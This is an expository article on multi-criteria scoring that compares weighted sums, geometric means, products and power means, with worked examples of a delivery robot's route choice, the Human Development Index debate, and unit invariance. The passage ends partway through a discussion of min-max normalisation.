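# Geometric-mean and product scoring: combining considerations and vetoes in decision systems

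## Combining several scores into one

Multi-criteria decision-making is the branch of operations research that deals with choosing among options when several considerations matter. A common method is to score each option on every consideration, combine those scores into one total, and take the option with the highest total. Programs that act on their own, such as video game characters and the planners in driverless cars, face the same task when they choose a move or a path. Adding the scores lets a high score on one consideration make up for a low score on another. Multiplying them also allows some of this, but a single zero makes the total zero, however high the other scores are.

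*Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (MacCrimmon, 1968), an early survey for the RAND Corporation, uses jobs and weapon systems as examples of options with several attributes. A job has prestige, a location, a salary and prospects of advancement, and a weapon system has vulnerability, reliability, cost and yield. People routinely choose among such options without a formula, but MacCrimmon argued that as the options and considerations multiply, the problem can exceed what a person, or even a whole organisation, can process.

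Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, lay the problem out as a table. Each row is an option (or "alternative"), each column is a consideration (a "criterion" or "attribute"), and each column has a weight for its importance. The raw figures often need converting before they can be combined, since dollars and miles are not on the same scale. Where more is better, Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, divide each figure by the largest in its column, so 600 becomes 0.857 if the largest is 700. Where less is better, as with cost, they divide the smallest figure in the column by each entry. Either way, the best entry gets a 1. The next step is to combine the figures in each row into one number.

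### The combining rules

An option has scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on $n$ considerations. Each score is between 0 and 1, and higher is always better. Consideration $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the weights are positive and add up to 1.

The weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

Because the weights add up to 1, $S$ is also the weighted arithmetic mean, and with equal weights it is the ordinary average. According to *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026), it remains one of the most widely used methods because it is intuitive and easy to compute.

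The plain product multiplies the scores together, and a score that enters a product in this way is a factor:

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

Weights cannot enter a product the way they enter a sum. Doubling one factor for every option would double every total and leave the ranking exactly as it was. The weighted product therefore uses the weights as powers:

$$W = \prod_{j=1}^{n} x_j^{\,w_j}$$

When the weights add up to 1, $W$ is the weighted geometric mean. If the weights are also equal, each is $1/n$ and $W$ becomes the ordinary geometric mean, $G = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}$. Because the weights are powers, a 1% rise in a score with weight $w$ raises the total by about $w$% (Tofallis, 2014, *Add or multiply?*).

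A decision-maker who combines scores by taking the minimum, $\min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, rates each option by its worst score alone and picks the option whose worst score is highest. This is why the method appears in MacCrimmon's survey under the name "maximin".

A hard filter sets a threshold $t_j$ on one or more considerations and removes every option with $x_j < t_j$. It does not rank the remaining options, so it needs to be combined with one of the other rules. A designer can also build the filter into the total by multiplying the rest of the score by a gate, a factor that equals 1 when the option passes and 0 when it fails.

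Three of these rules belong to one family, the power means, which have a single parameter $p$:

$$M_p = \left( \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$, the weighted power mean is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Intermediate values of $p$ give intermediate rules, including compromises between adding and multiplying.

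### Three routes for a delivery robot

A delivery robot must choose among three routes. It scores each route on speed, remaining battery charge and pedestrian safety, with equal weight on each. A safety score of 0 means the route fails completely on safety because it runs through a crowd that the robot cannot cross without hitting someone.

| Route | Speed | Battery | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Plain product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
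|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.216 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.650 | 0.2205 | 0.604 | 0.35 |

For route C, the arithmetic mean is $(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.35)/3 = 0.65$. The product is $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.35 = 0.2205$, and its cube root, 0.604, is the geometric mean. The other rows are calculated the same way.

If the robot ranks routes by the arithmetic mean of their scores, it chooses route A, through the crowd. With the geometric mean it narrowly chooses C, and with the minimum it chooses B. With a hard filter, the choice depends on the threshold. If the robot removes every route with a safety score below 0.3 and ranks the rest by their average score, it drops A and chooses C. A threshold of 0.5 also rules out C, leaving only B.

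The plain product and the geometric mean put the routes in the same order, C, B, A, because the geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product, and taking a root never changes which of two non-negative numbers is larger. A program that only needs the winner can therefore skip the root. This doesn't work when options have different numbers of factors, since every extra factor below 1 shrinks the product.

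The root does matter when someone uses the value of the score itself. Route B scores 0.6 on everything, so its geometric mean is also 0.6, but its plain product is 0.216, which makes it look like a bad route. Anyone who compares the combined score with a fixed pass mark, or adds it to another quantity, needs to know whether it is the geometric mean or the product.

The choice between the routes changes as $p$ falls in the power mean. At $p = 1/2$ the totals are 0.444 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.628 for C, so A is already last. Its total stays above zero until $p$ reaches 0, the geometric mean, where its safety score reduces the total to zero. At $p = -1$, the harmonic mean, C falls to 0.556 and B ranks first, as it does under the minimum.

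### Trade-offs and vetoes

A trade-off, also called compensation in the literature, occurs when a gain on one consideration makes up for a loss on another. Route A scores 0.1 higher than route C on speed and 0.3 higher on battery, but 0.35 lower on safety. A wins under the arithmetic mean because its gains total 0.4, which is more than its loss. It wins even though the loss leaves it at complete failure on safety, because the mean gives no extra weight to reaching that point.

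A veto lets one consideration rule out an option whatever its other scores. The geometric mean gives A a total of 0 because its safety score is 0, and a faster route or a fuller battery cannot change that. The geometric mean still permits trade-offs among positive scores, which is how C beats B. Going from B to C multiplies the speed score by 1.5, the battery score by 1.167 and the safety score by 0.583. These ratios multiply to 1.021, so C's product is about 2% higher. The minimum does not permit such trade-offs, so C's total stays at 0.35 however fast the route becomes.

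It is tempting to think that a large enough weight on safety would give a weighted sum the same veto. Suppose safety has weight $w$ and the other two considerations share the remainder equally. Route A's total is then $1 - w$, route B's is 0.6 and route C's is $0.8 - 0.45w$. A wins as long as $w$ is below about 0.364, C wins from there to about 0.444, and B wins above that. So a modest increase from one third does get rid of A, but only because B and C happen to be available. At $w = 0.4$ route A still has a total of 0.6, and it would beat a route that scored 0.5 on everything. In the weighted product A's total is 0 at every positive weight, with any set of rivals. (C's narrow win over B does depend on the weights: it disappears once safety's weight passes about 0.342.)

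Sometimes no choice of weights will make a weighted sum pick a balanced option. Tofallis describes a manager hiring an assistant on skill and personality. Two candidates score (1, 9) and (9, 1), and a third is middling on both. If the third scores (4, 4), a weighted sum never picks that candidate, because one of the other two always gets at least 5. The product gives the third candidate 16 and the others 9 each. Tofallis borrows the name "linearity trap" for this, and cites a case that Andrzej Wierzbicki reported from Poland, where a new law on public tenders required greater transparency about the weights. The organisers soon found that they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

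Edalatpanah (2026), who proposes a hybrid of sums and products in *PEJWAK*, objects that a sum may hide a severe shortfall behind strong scores, while a single zero in a product erases everything the option achieved elsewhere. Wang and Rangaiah count the product's sensitivity to a very poor score as a strength in risk-averse applications, but list disqualification by a single zero among its limitations. Whether a veto is welcome depends on who or what holds it. Tofallis points out that when a panel multiplies its members' marks, one member's zero acts as a veto, so a panel that does not want this has to forbid zeros.

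The weighted sum and the weighted product give nearly the same ranking on many tables. Wang and Rangaiah scored four options on three considerations with both rules, and the same option came first each time, with 0.839 under the sum and 0.833 under the product. Only the bottom two options changed places. One had scores of 1, 0.857 and 0.361, and the other had 0.548, 1 and 0.471. The product ranked the 0.548 option higher, and its worst score was less bad. Tofallis multiplied the raw figures of 83 British business schools and compared the resulting order with a published league table that adds up standardised scores. Schools moved by less than one place on average. The two methods also treated the raw figures differently, so this is not a clean test of the combining rule, but it suggests that the choice of rule may make little difference to an ordinary ranking. It matters for the robot's choice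 because one route has a zero and the other two have similar scores.

### Where the weighted product comes from

Operations researchers usually trace the weighted product to two books. Wang and Rangaiah credit Miller and Starr's *Executive decisions and operations research* (1969). Triantaphyllou and colleagues cite both that book and a physics book, Bridgman's *Dimensional Analysis* (1922). The 1969 volume is a second edition, so the method may be somewhat older than the date usually given.

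Bridgman's subject was measurement. Some quantities, such as length and time, people measure directly, and others, such as velocity, they calculate from those. Bridgman required that the ratio between two values of a calculated quantity should not depend on the units: a car that is three times as fast as another in miles per hour must also be three times as fast in metres per second. Let the calculated quantity be $f(\alpha, \beta, \dots)$. Shrinking the units of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ multiplies their values by some $x$ and $y$, so the requirement for any two cases 1 and 2 is

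$$\frac{f(x\alpha_1, y\beta_1, \dots)}{f(x\alpha_2, y\beta_2, \dots)} = \frac{f(\alpha_1, \beta_1, \dots)}{f(\alpha_2, \beta_2, \dots)}$$

for all $x$ and $y$. Differentiating with respect to $x$ and then setting $x$ and $y$ to 1 shows that $\frac{\alpha}{f}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha}$ has the same value in both cases. Since the two cases were arbitrary, that value is a constant, $a$, and integrating gives $f$ as $\alpha^a$ times something that depends only on the other quantities. Repeating the step for $\beta$ and the rest leaves

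$$f = C\,\alpha^a \beta^b \cdots$$

which is a weighted product, apart from the constant $C$ and the fact that the powers need not be positive or add up to 1.

The decision rule inherits this indifference to units. Triantaphyllou and colleagues write it as a comparison between two options $K$ and $L$, with $x_{Kj}$ for the score of $K$ on consideration $j$:

$$R(K/L) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left( \frac{x_{Kj}}{x_{Lj}} \right)^{w_j}$$

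Option $K$ is better when $R$, the product of the ratios each raised to the power of its weight, is greater than 1. Each ratio divides dollars by dollars or minutes by minutes, so the units cancel, which is why the method is also called "dimensionless analysis". A weighted sum of raw figures in mixed units adds dollars to minutes. In one worked example, the weights are 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25, and two of the options have values of (25, 20, 15, 30) and (10, 30, 20, 30). The second option has the higher weighted sum, 22 to 21.5, but $R$ for the first option over the second is 1.007, so the first ranks higher under the ratio method.

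Bridgman's proof concerns quantities like velocity and force, and it gives no reason to think that the desirability of a route or a job candidate is that kind of quantity. In physics, the definition of a quantity determines the powers (velocity is length to the power 1 times time to the power −1), but a decision-maker who uses the formula has to choose them.

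## How one low factor pulls down a product

### The product as a sum of logarithms

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition and powers into multiplication: $\ln(ab) = \ln a + \ln b$, and $\ln(a^w) = w \ln a$. Applied to the weighted product, these two rules give

$$\ln W = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \ln x_j$$

The log of the weighted product, $\ln W$, is a weighted sum of the logs of the scores. The log of a number rises whenever the number does, so ranking options by $\ln W$ gives the same order as ranking them by $W$. The differences between multiplying and adding scores all come from the shape of the log curve between 0 and 1.

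A perfect score of 1 has a log of 0, so it adds nothing to $\ln W$, and any lower score subtracts from it. The log is −0.11 for a score of 0.9, −0.69 for 0.5, −2.30 for 0.1 and −4.61 for 0.01, and it approaches minus infinity as the score approaches zero. Each halving of a score subtracts 0.69 times the score's weight, whether the score falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01. In a weighted sum of the scores themselves, the first fall would lower the total fifty times as much as the second.

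For the robot's route C, the logs of speed, battery and safety are −0.105, −0.357 and −1.050. Their average is −0.504, and $e^{-0.504}$ is 0.604, the geometric mean found earlier. Safety accounts for 69% of the shortfall from a perfect total, against 62% under the arithmetic mean, which is a modest difference. If safety fell to 0.01 with the other scores unchanged, its share would be 91% under the geometric mean and 71% under the arithmetic mean. For route A, the three logs are 0, 0 and minus infinity. Adding any finite number to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, so the one zero score vetoes the route whatever the other scores are.

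### Marginal values and exchange rates

How much does a small improvement in one factor add to the total? Differentiating both sides of the log form with respect to $x_j$ gives $\frac{1}{W}\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_j}$ on the left and $\frac{w_j}{x_j}$ on the right, so

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_j} = \frac{w_j W}{x_j}$$

In a weighted product, the marginal value of a factor is its weight times the total score, divided by the factor's value. On route C this is 0.224 for speed, 0.288 for battery and 0.575 for safety. Under the arithmetic mean it is 0.333 for all three factors on every route, because the marginal value in a weighted sum is the weight.

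When the weights are equal, a small increase raises the total most if it is made to the lowest score, because the factor is in the denominator. The total is in the numerator, so an increase also has more effect when the other factors are high. Raising safety from 0.35 to 0.36 adds about 0.0057 to route C's total, but only 0.0026 on a route with the same safety score, a speed of 0.3 and a battery score of 0.2. Economists call this complementarity. Fixing one fault in an option that has several therefore raises its total only a little.

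Dividing one marginal value by another gives the exchange rate between two factors, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. The total cancels:

$$\frac{\partial W / \partial x_i}{\partial W / \partial x_j} = \frac{w_i}{w_j} \cdot \frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

For small changes, this is the amount of $x_j$ that makes up for losing one unit of $x_i$. On route C the rate for safety in terms of speed is $0.9/0.35 = 2.57$, so 0.01 of safety is worth about 0.026 of speed. With equal weights in a sum, 0.01 of safety is worth 0.01 of speed on every route. The product also has a rate of one to one on route B, which scores 0.6 on everything. The two rules give the same rate for small changes to a balanced option, and their rates differ more as the option's scores spread apart.

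The rate at which speed must rise to offset a small loss of safety increases as safety falls. If route C's safety score falls to 0.34, its speed score has to rise to 0.926 to keep the product at 0.2205. If safety falls to 0.315, speed has to rise to 1, the maximum, so a faster route can't compensate for any further loss. At a speed score of 0.9, the rate is 9 to 1 when the safety score is 0.1 and 90 to 1 when it is 0.01.

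In percentages, though, the rate is constant. With equal weights, a 1% loss of safety always lowers the score about as much as a 1% loss of speed. Tofallis uses this fact in a test for choosing between adding and multiplying. The decision-maker first says how many units of one consideration they would give up for one more unit of another, and whether that rate would hold across the full range of the available options. If it would for every consideration, they should add. If not, they answer the same question in percentages, and if the percentage rate holds, they should multiply. Someone who would work eight hours a day for $50 an hour, but would want a higher rate for a twenty-hour day, fails the first version. Neither rule describes the preferences of someone who fails both. Tofallis concedes that a sum may still be an adequate approximation when the options differ only a little.

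### Why the weights are exponents

Doubling every safety score does not change the ranking of the routes. Since $\ln(2x) = \ln 2 + \ln x$, the doubling adds the same constant to every route's log total.

Squaring the safety score does make safety count for more, because it doubles the log instead of shifting it, and so doubles the gaps between options on that consideration. The product is then 0.130 for B and 0.077 for C, and B wins. On route C, the exchange rate for safety in terms of speed rises from 2.57 to 5.14. (Only the ratios between exponents matter for the ranking, so exponents of 1, 1 and 2 give the same order as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.)

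This insensitivity to constants is useful when the considerations come in different units. In an example from Tofallis, one candidate scores 9 and 3 on two attributes and another scores 1 and 8. The first attribute is in thousands of dollars and has a weight of 2/5, and the second is in years of experience and has a weight of 3/5. If an analyst divides each column by its largest entry and adds the weighted results, the second candidate wins by 0.644 to 0.625. If the analyst divides by the column total instead, the first candidate wins by 0.524 to 0.476. With the same weights, a year of experience is worth about $1,700 after the first conversion and $1,360 after the second. In a weighted product, each conversion only multiplies a column by a constant, so the first candidate's score is 1.34 times the second's either way. Moving a scale's zero point, however, does change the result.

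### Which averages a single zero wipes out

The power means, $M_p = \left( \sum_j w_j x_j^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$, show how much of this behaviour is specific to the product. If one score, $x_k$, is zero and the others are positive, then for any $p$ above 0 the term for $x_k$ is zero but the remaining terms are positive, so $M_p$ is positive. When all the other scores are 1, as on route A, $M_p$ equals $(1 - w_k)^{1/p}$. With equal weights, that is only 0.017 at $p = 0.1$.

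At $p = 0$ the power mean is the weighted product, so one zero factor makes the total zero. If $p$ is below 0, then $x_k^{\,p}$ is 1 divided by a positive power of $x_k$, so it and the whole sum grow without limit as $x_k$ falls towards zero. The outer exponent $1/p$ is negative, so the total falls to zero as the sum grows. (At $x_k = 0$ exactly, the formula divides by zero, so we must define the total as this limit.) A single zero therefore forces the total to zero exactly when $p$ is zero or below.

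Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, writes the same family in terms of the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, where $p = 1 - 1/\sigma$. The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two scores has to change, with the total held constant, to move their exchange rate by 1%. It is infinite for the weighted sum, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. With general weights, the marginal value in a power mean is

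$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial x_j} = w_j \left( \frac{M_p}{x_j} \right)^{1-p}$$

and the exchange rate is $\frac{w_i}{w_j}\left(\frac{x_j}{x_i}\right)^{1-p}$. For safety in terms of speed on route C, that gives 1 at $p = 1$, 1.60 at $p = 1/2$, 2.57 at $p = 0$ and 6.61 at $p = -1$.

The table below gives the totals for a route with perfect speed and battery scores, as its safety score falls. The weights are equal.

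| Safety | Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | $p = 1/2$ | Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.596 | 0.464 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.670 | 0.490 | 0.215 | 0.029 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.459 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean stays well above zero until one score is almost zero. If safety scores 0.001 and the other two scores are 1, the total is still 0.1, and it falls to zero only as safety loses that last 0.001. Under the harmonic mean, the total is already close to zero at that point. Fleurbaey plots the marginal value of one score as it approaches zero while the other two stay at 0.5, and finds the most awkward behaviour at an elasticity of about 1, which is the geometric mean. Even there, the marginal value stays below 3 until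 the score drops under 0.02, compared with a constant 1/3 under the arithmetic mean.

So a low score is not yet a veto. A route with perfect speed and battery scores and a safety score of 0.25 has a product of 0.25, which beats both B and C, although its safety score is lower than either of theirs. What a low factor does is put a ceiling on the total. Since no other factor can exceed 1,

$$W \le x_j^{\,w_j}$$

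for every consideration $j$. To beat route C with equal weights, a route needs more than 0.2205 on each of the three considerations. That works like a pass mark, but the designer didn't set it. It depends on how good the best rival is, and if the best rival scored 0.3 on everything, a route with a safety score of 0.03 and full marks elsewhere would win.

How far a low score pulls down the total also depends on its weight. A score of 0.01 caps the total at 0.215 if its weight is one third, but at 0.631 if its weight is one tenth. An option that scores 0.01 on one of ten equally weighted considerations and 1 on the other nine therefore still beats an option that scores 0.6 on all ten. If the 0.01 drops to 0, the first option's total drops to 0 as well.

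### The Human Development Index

The best-documented argument over exchange rates of this kind concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person into one number for each country. The HDI was the arithmetic mean of three scores between 0 and 1 until 2010, when the UNDP switched to their geometric mean.

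Jeni Klugman, who directed the office that produces the index, and Milorad Kovacevic, its head of statistics, object in *Measuring Wellbeing* (2011) that in the old formula the priority of health or schooling did not depend on how much of it a country already had. Rodríguez (2010), who was the office's head of research, makes the same complaint in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. A longer version of the piece gives the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic, which should put more effort into health than before, but under a constant exchange rate it has no reason to.

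Klugman and Kovacevic wanted to allow some trade-offs between components. A person whose disability makes communication difficult can partly compensate through education, for instance by learning Braille, but schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They describe the geometric mean's elasticity of substitution of 1 as a compromise between full substitution and none. They admit that many other values would also have been compromises, but say they preferred 1 because rescaling a component then doesn't change the rankings. They also accept that a country at the minimum on any component gets an index of zero.

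Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) that in the new Human Development Index (HDI), an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person but shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore raise the country's HDI.

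These figures follow from the exchange-rate formula and the way the UNDP scores each component. In 2010 the life expectancy score was $(L - 20)/63.2$, where $L$ is life expectancy in years. The income score was $\ln(y/163)/\ln(108{,}211/163)$, where $y$ is income per person in dollars, adjusted for differences in prices. An extra year raises the life expectancy score by a fraction $1/(L - 20)$ of itself, and an extra dollar raises the income score by a fraction $1/(y \ln(y/163))$ of itself. With equal weights, the value of a year in dollars is the first fraction divided by the second:

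$$\text{value of a year} = \frac{y \,\ln(y/163)}{L - 20}$$

Schooling and both upper limits cancel out. The value is $0.50 for a country with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, and about $8,700 for one with an income of $79,000 and a life expectancy of 76.

The arithmetic mean of the same scores would value a year at 10.3% of income in every country, which is $18 in the poor country and about $8,100 in the rich one. Switching to the geometric mean multiplies this value by the income score divided by the life expectancy score, so it lowers the value of a year wherever income is the lower score. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value in all but eight of 169 countries, and that the new upper and lower limits did not cause the large fall in poor countries. The poor country's life expectancy score is 0.43 and its income score is 0.012. Because income is so low, an extra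 dollar raises the index a lot, and an extra year is worth little in comparison. The value of that year is also sensitive to the lower limit on income, and would have been $3.69 if the limit had been $100 instead of $163.

Ravallion points out that a year of life in the index is worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, while income is only 460 times as high. The arithmetic mean would have produced a factor of 460, because the index uses the log of income, so an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. The geometric mean multiplies that factor by about 37.

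Rodríguez replied that the HDI is an index of capabilities (the opportunities people have to lead lives they value), not of welfare. On this reading, the exchange rates describe how much income and health each contribute to capabilities, and it is "incorrect to read these numbers as 'values' of anything". The ratio is huge because extra income does very little for capabilities in a rich country. This reasonably explains the factor of 460, but not the remaining 37. According to the longer version of the reply, which addresses the 37 more directly, a formula that stops treating components as perfect substitutes automatically gives priority to whichever one is furthest behind.

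Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, argued that Rodríguez could not consistently criticise the old index for its constant exchange rates and then say that exchange rates were beside the point. Ravallion agreed that the old formula was dubious, but argued that the UNDP could have fixed it with an index proposed by Satya Chakravarty. That index raises each score to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging, so it ranks countries the same way as a power mean with $p$ between 0 and 1, and a single zero does not reduce the total to zero. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion's version also dropped the log of income without giving an ethical reason. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates than the HDI, but that the HDI produces more sensible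 rankings.

Ravallion has the stronger case when a total is used to make choices, because a program that picks the action with the highest total always applies the trade-offs built into that total, while readers of a league table can ignore them. If the program used the 2010 index as its total, it would accept the trade at 52 cents.

The economist Sudhir Anand raised a different objection to the new formula. According to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, he held that an extra year of life should have the same value in a rich country as in a poor one. The old index valued the year equally in index points, though not in dollars. The new index multiplies a country's life expectancy score by its income and schooling scores, so if two countries have the same life expectancy, an extra year adds more points in the one where people are richer and better educated.

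Fleurbaey defends the new formula on this point. Anyone would rather spend an extra year of life with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so it makes sense for the year to add more to Italy's score. Whether the world should extend lives in Italy or in Zimbabwe is a separate question, which a second formula should settle by combining the countries' scores and giving priority to the worst off. The UNDP publishes only the list of scores, and Fleurbaey thinks readers mistake it for the second formula. The argument works if someone supplies that formula, but simply adding up the scores would direct help towards the places where a year adds most.

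The index is still a geometric mean. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* gives the current limits as 20 to 85 years for life expectancy and $100 to $75,000 for income. With the figures in UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), an extra year of life expectancy is worth about $2,100 in Costa Rica, or 9.0% of income, and about $4,200 in Romania, or 10.7%. With an arithmetic mean, it would be worth 10.2% of income in both countries. None of these scores is low, and the two means give similar exchange rates between life expectancy and income.

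## What counts as zero

The lower limit on income in the Human Development Index is the income that scores 0, and a product is far more sensitive than a sum to where that limit is set. Lowering it from $163 to $100 multiplies the value of a year of life in the poorest country by about seven under the geometric mean, but would raise that value by only about 8% under an arithmetic mean.

### Ratio scales and interval scales

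A ratio scale has a true zero, the point at which none of the quantity is present, and only its unit is arbitrary. Converting kilograms to pounds multiplies every mass by the same number, so 0 kilograms is also 0 pounds. On an interval scale, both the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, so 0°C becomes 32°F. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, call a statement meaningful if no permitted conversion changes whether it is true. "80°F is twice 40°F" is not meaningful in this sense, because the same temperatures are 26.67°C and 4.44°C.

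Products tolerate a change of unit, and sums tolerate a change of zero. Suppose an analyst takes one consideration, $k$, and multiplies every option's score on it by a positive number $a$, or adds a number $b$ to every option's score on it:

$$(a x_k)^{w_k} \prod_{j \neq k} x_j^{w_j} = a^{w_k}\, W$$

$$w_k (x_k + b) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j x_j = S + w_k b$$

Changing the unit multiplies every option's product by the same number, $a^{w_k}$, and changing the zero adds the same number, $w_k b$, to every option's sum, so neither change affects the ranking.

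Moving a factor's zero point can change the ranking by product, and rescaling a factor can change the ranking by sum. The delivery robot's battery gauge might read 0 when the battery is flat, or when only an emergency reserve is left. If the reserve is 0.2, counting it adds 0.2 to every battery score. The products are then 0.288 for route B and 0.2835 for route C, so B overtakes C although nothing about the routes has changed. The sums keep their order because each rises by 0.2. Doubling every safety score, however, reverses the order of the original sums, from A 2.0, C 1.95 and B 1.8 to B 2.4, C 2.3 and A 2.0.

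*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on measuring search engine quality, gives an example using temperatures in Paris and Rome. Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27), but Rome has the higher one in Fahrenheit (48.17 against 46.74).

Star ratings have the same problem. Suppose one hotel gets five stars for comfort and one for location, and another gets two for each. Their products are 5 and 4. If the website relabels the same ratings on a scale of 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, which rules out the hotel that had ranked first.

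### Rules that ignore the units

Environmental indices often combine quantities that have true zeros but no common unit. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives Dutch figures for two pollutants. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers falls from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have decreased. If phosphorus is measured in tenths of a kiloton, the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by 1.8% with either unit.

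Other formulas might share this property. *Determining merged relative scores* contains a theorem that rules nearly all of them out. For positive scores, a continuous total $u$ keeps its ranking under every change of units if and only if it has the form

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = h\!\left(x_1^{c_1} x_2^{c_2} \cdots x_n^{c_n}\right)$$

where the $c_j$ are constants and $h$ is continuous and strictly monotonic. The function $h$ only relabels the totals, so the ranking is always that of a weighted product. (A constant can be negative, which suits a consideration on which less is better.)

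In logs, a change of unit adds the same constant to every option's score on one criterion. A ranking that doesn't depend on units must therefore stay the same when all the options shift together in any direction, so options that tie must still tie after every such shift. If the ranking is also continuous, the surfaces of equally good options are flat and parallel, which makes the rule a weighted sum of the logs.

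Two further conditions narrow the weighted product to the ordinary geometric mean. If the rule treats all the scores alike, the exponents must be equal. If it also returns $x$ whenever every score is $x$, it must be the $n$-th root of the product. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, examined many combinations of such conditions for different types of scale. The arithmetic mean was the only rule that met the conditions in many cases, and the geometric mean was in even more.

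Product scoring can combine marks from a panel of experts, among other uses. Tofallis describes a judge who never gives more than 9 out of 10 because a 10 would imply perfection. If all of that judge's marks are nine tenths of what a colleague would give, the judge is in effect using a different unit. This doesn't change the ranking by products, but it gives the judge less influence on a sum.

Welsch also describes broader results that he and Udo Ebert proved in 2004. They asked which continuous rankings stay the same under each kind of conversion, requiring that an improvement on every variable improve the total.

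| What the analyst may change | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|
| The unit of each variable separately | Weighted product |
| One unit that all the variables share | Power means, among others |
| The zero of each variable separately, and one shared unit | Weighted sum |
| The zero and the unit of each variable separately | Ranking by one variable alone |

In the case shown in the last row, there is no way to combine considerations. Welsch adds that mixing the two types of scale is no better. Some water quality indices, for example, combine temperature, which has an arbitrary zero, with the mass of pollutants, which has a true one. The only rankings that stay the same under every conversion are those based on temperature alone or pollutants alone.

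The power means appear only in the second row, where all the variables share a unit. A power mean with $p = 1/2$ doesn't let a single zero veto an option, but when the variables have different units, its ranking depends on how the analyst scales the units relative to one another.

### Why the veto comes with the product

The theorem about positive scores doesn't cover scores of zero, which matter most for vetoes. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, included zeros in their study of how a society ranks outcomes by its members' utilities, where each utility has a true zero and its own unit. They assumed that the ranking is continuous, doesn't depend on the choice of units, and places one outcome above another if everyone is better off, a condition known as Weak Pareto. When utilities can be zero or positive, the ranking must again be that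 of a weighted product. Any ranking that meets these conditions therefore gives a veto to each person whose utility has a positive weight, because a zero for that person makes the whole product zero.

Strong Pareto is stricter and requires an outcome to rank higher if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. A product breaks this rule at zero. If the robot's route A became even faster, its total would still be 0, so the robot would be indifferent between the original route and the better one. Weymark and Tsui found that when zeros are possible, no continuous ranking satisfies Strong Pareto and does not depend on the units. When every utility is positive, the weighted product meets both conditions.

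The invariance argument doesn't justify multiplying factors that already share a meaningful unit. If two factors are both probabilities, an analyst can't justify doubling one and leaving the other unchanged, so the case for multiplying them has to come from how the probabilities are related. Welsch also warns that the product fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, and an analyst may think that pollutants substitute for one another less easily than that. Choosing the product for its invariance would then impose a trade-off that nobody chose on its merits.

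### True zeros and lowest scores

Suppose someone without medical training is comparing three jobs. They score each job from 0 to 10 on value to society (weighted 40%), personal fit (30%) and pay (30%).

| Job | Value to society | Fit | Pay | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Advertising analyst | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

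The weighted sum recommends surgery, but the product recommends teaching because surgery scores 0 for fit. This veto is right, since the 0 means that no hospital could employ this person as a surgeon. If the scale had started at 1, surgery would have had a product of 5.0, ahead of any job that scored 4 on everything.

The geometric mean suits this table because the scale starts at 0 and 0 means none. But a decision-maker may not want every true zero to act as a veto. An unpaid post would have a true zero for pay, and someone with savings might still take it.

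Many analysts rescale their data in a way that destroys the true zero. Min-max normalisation, also called range normalisation, replaces each score by

$$\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

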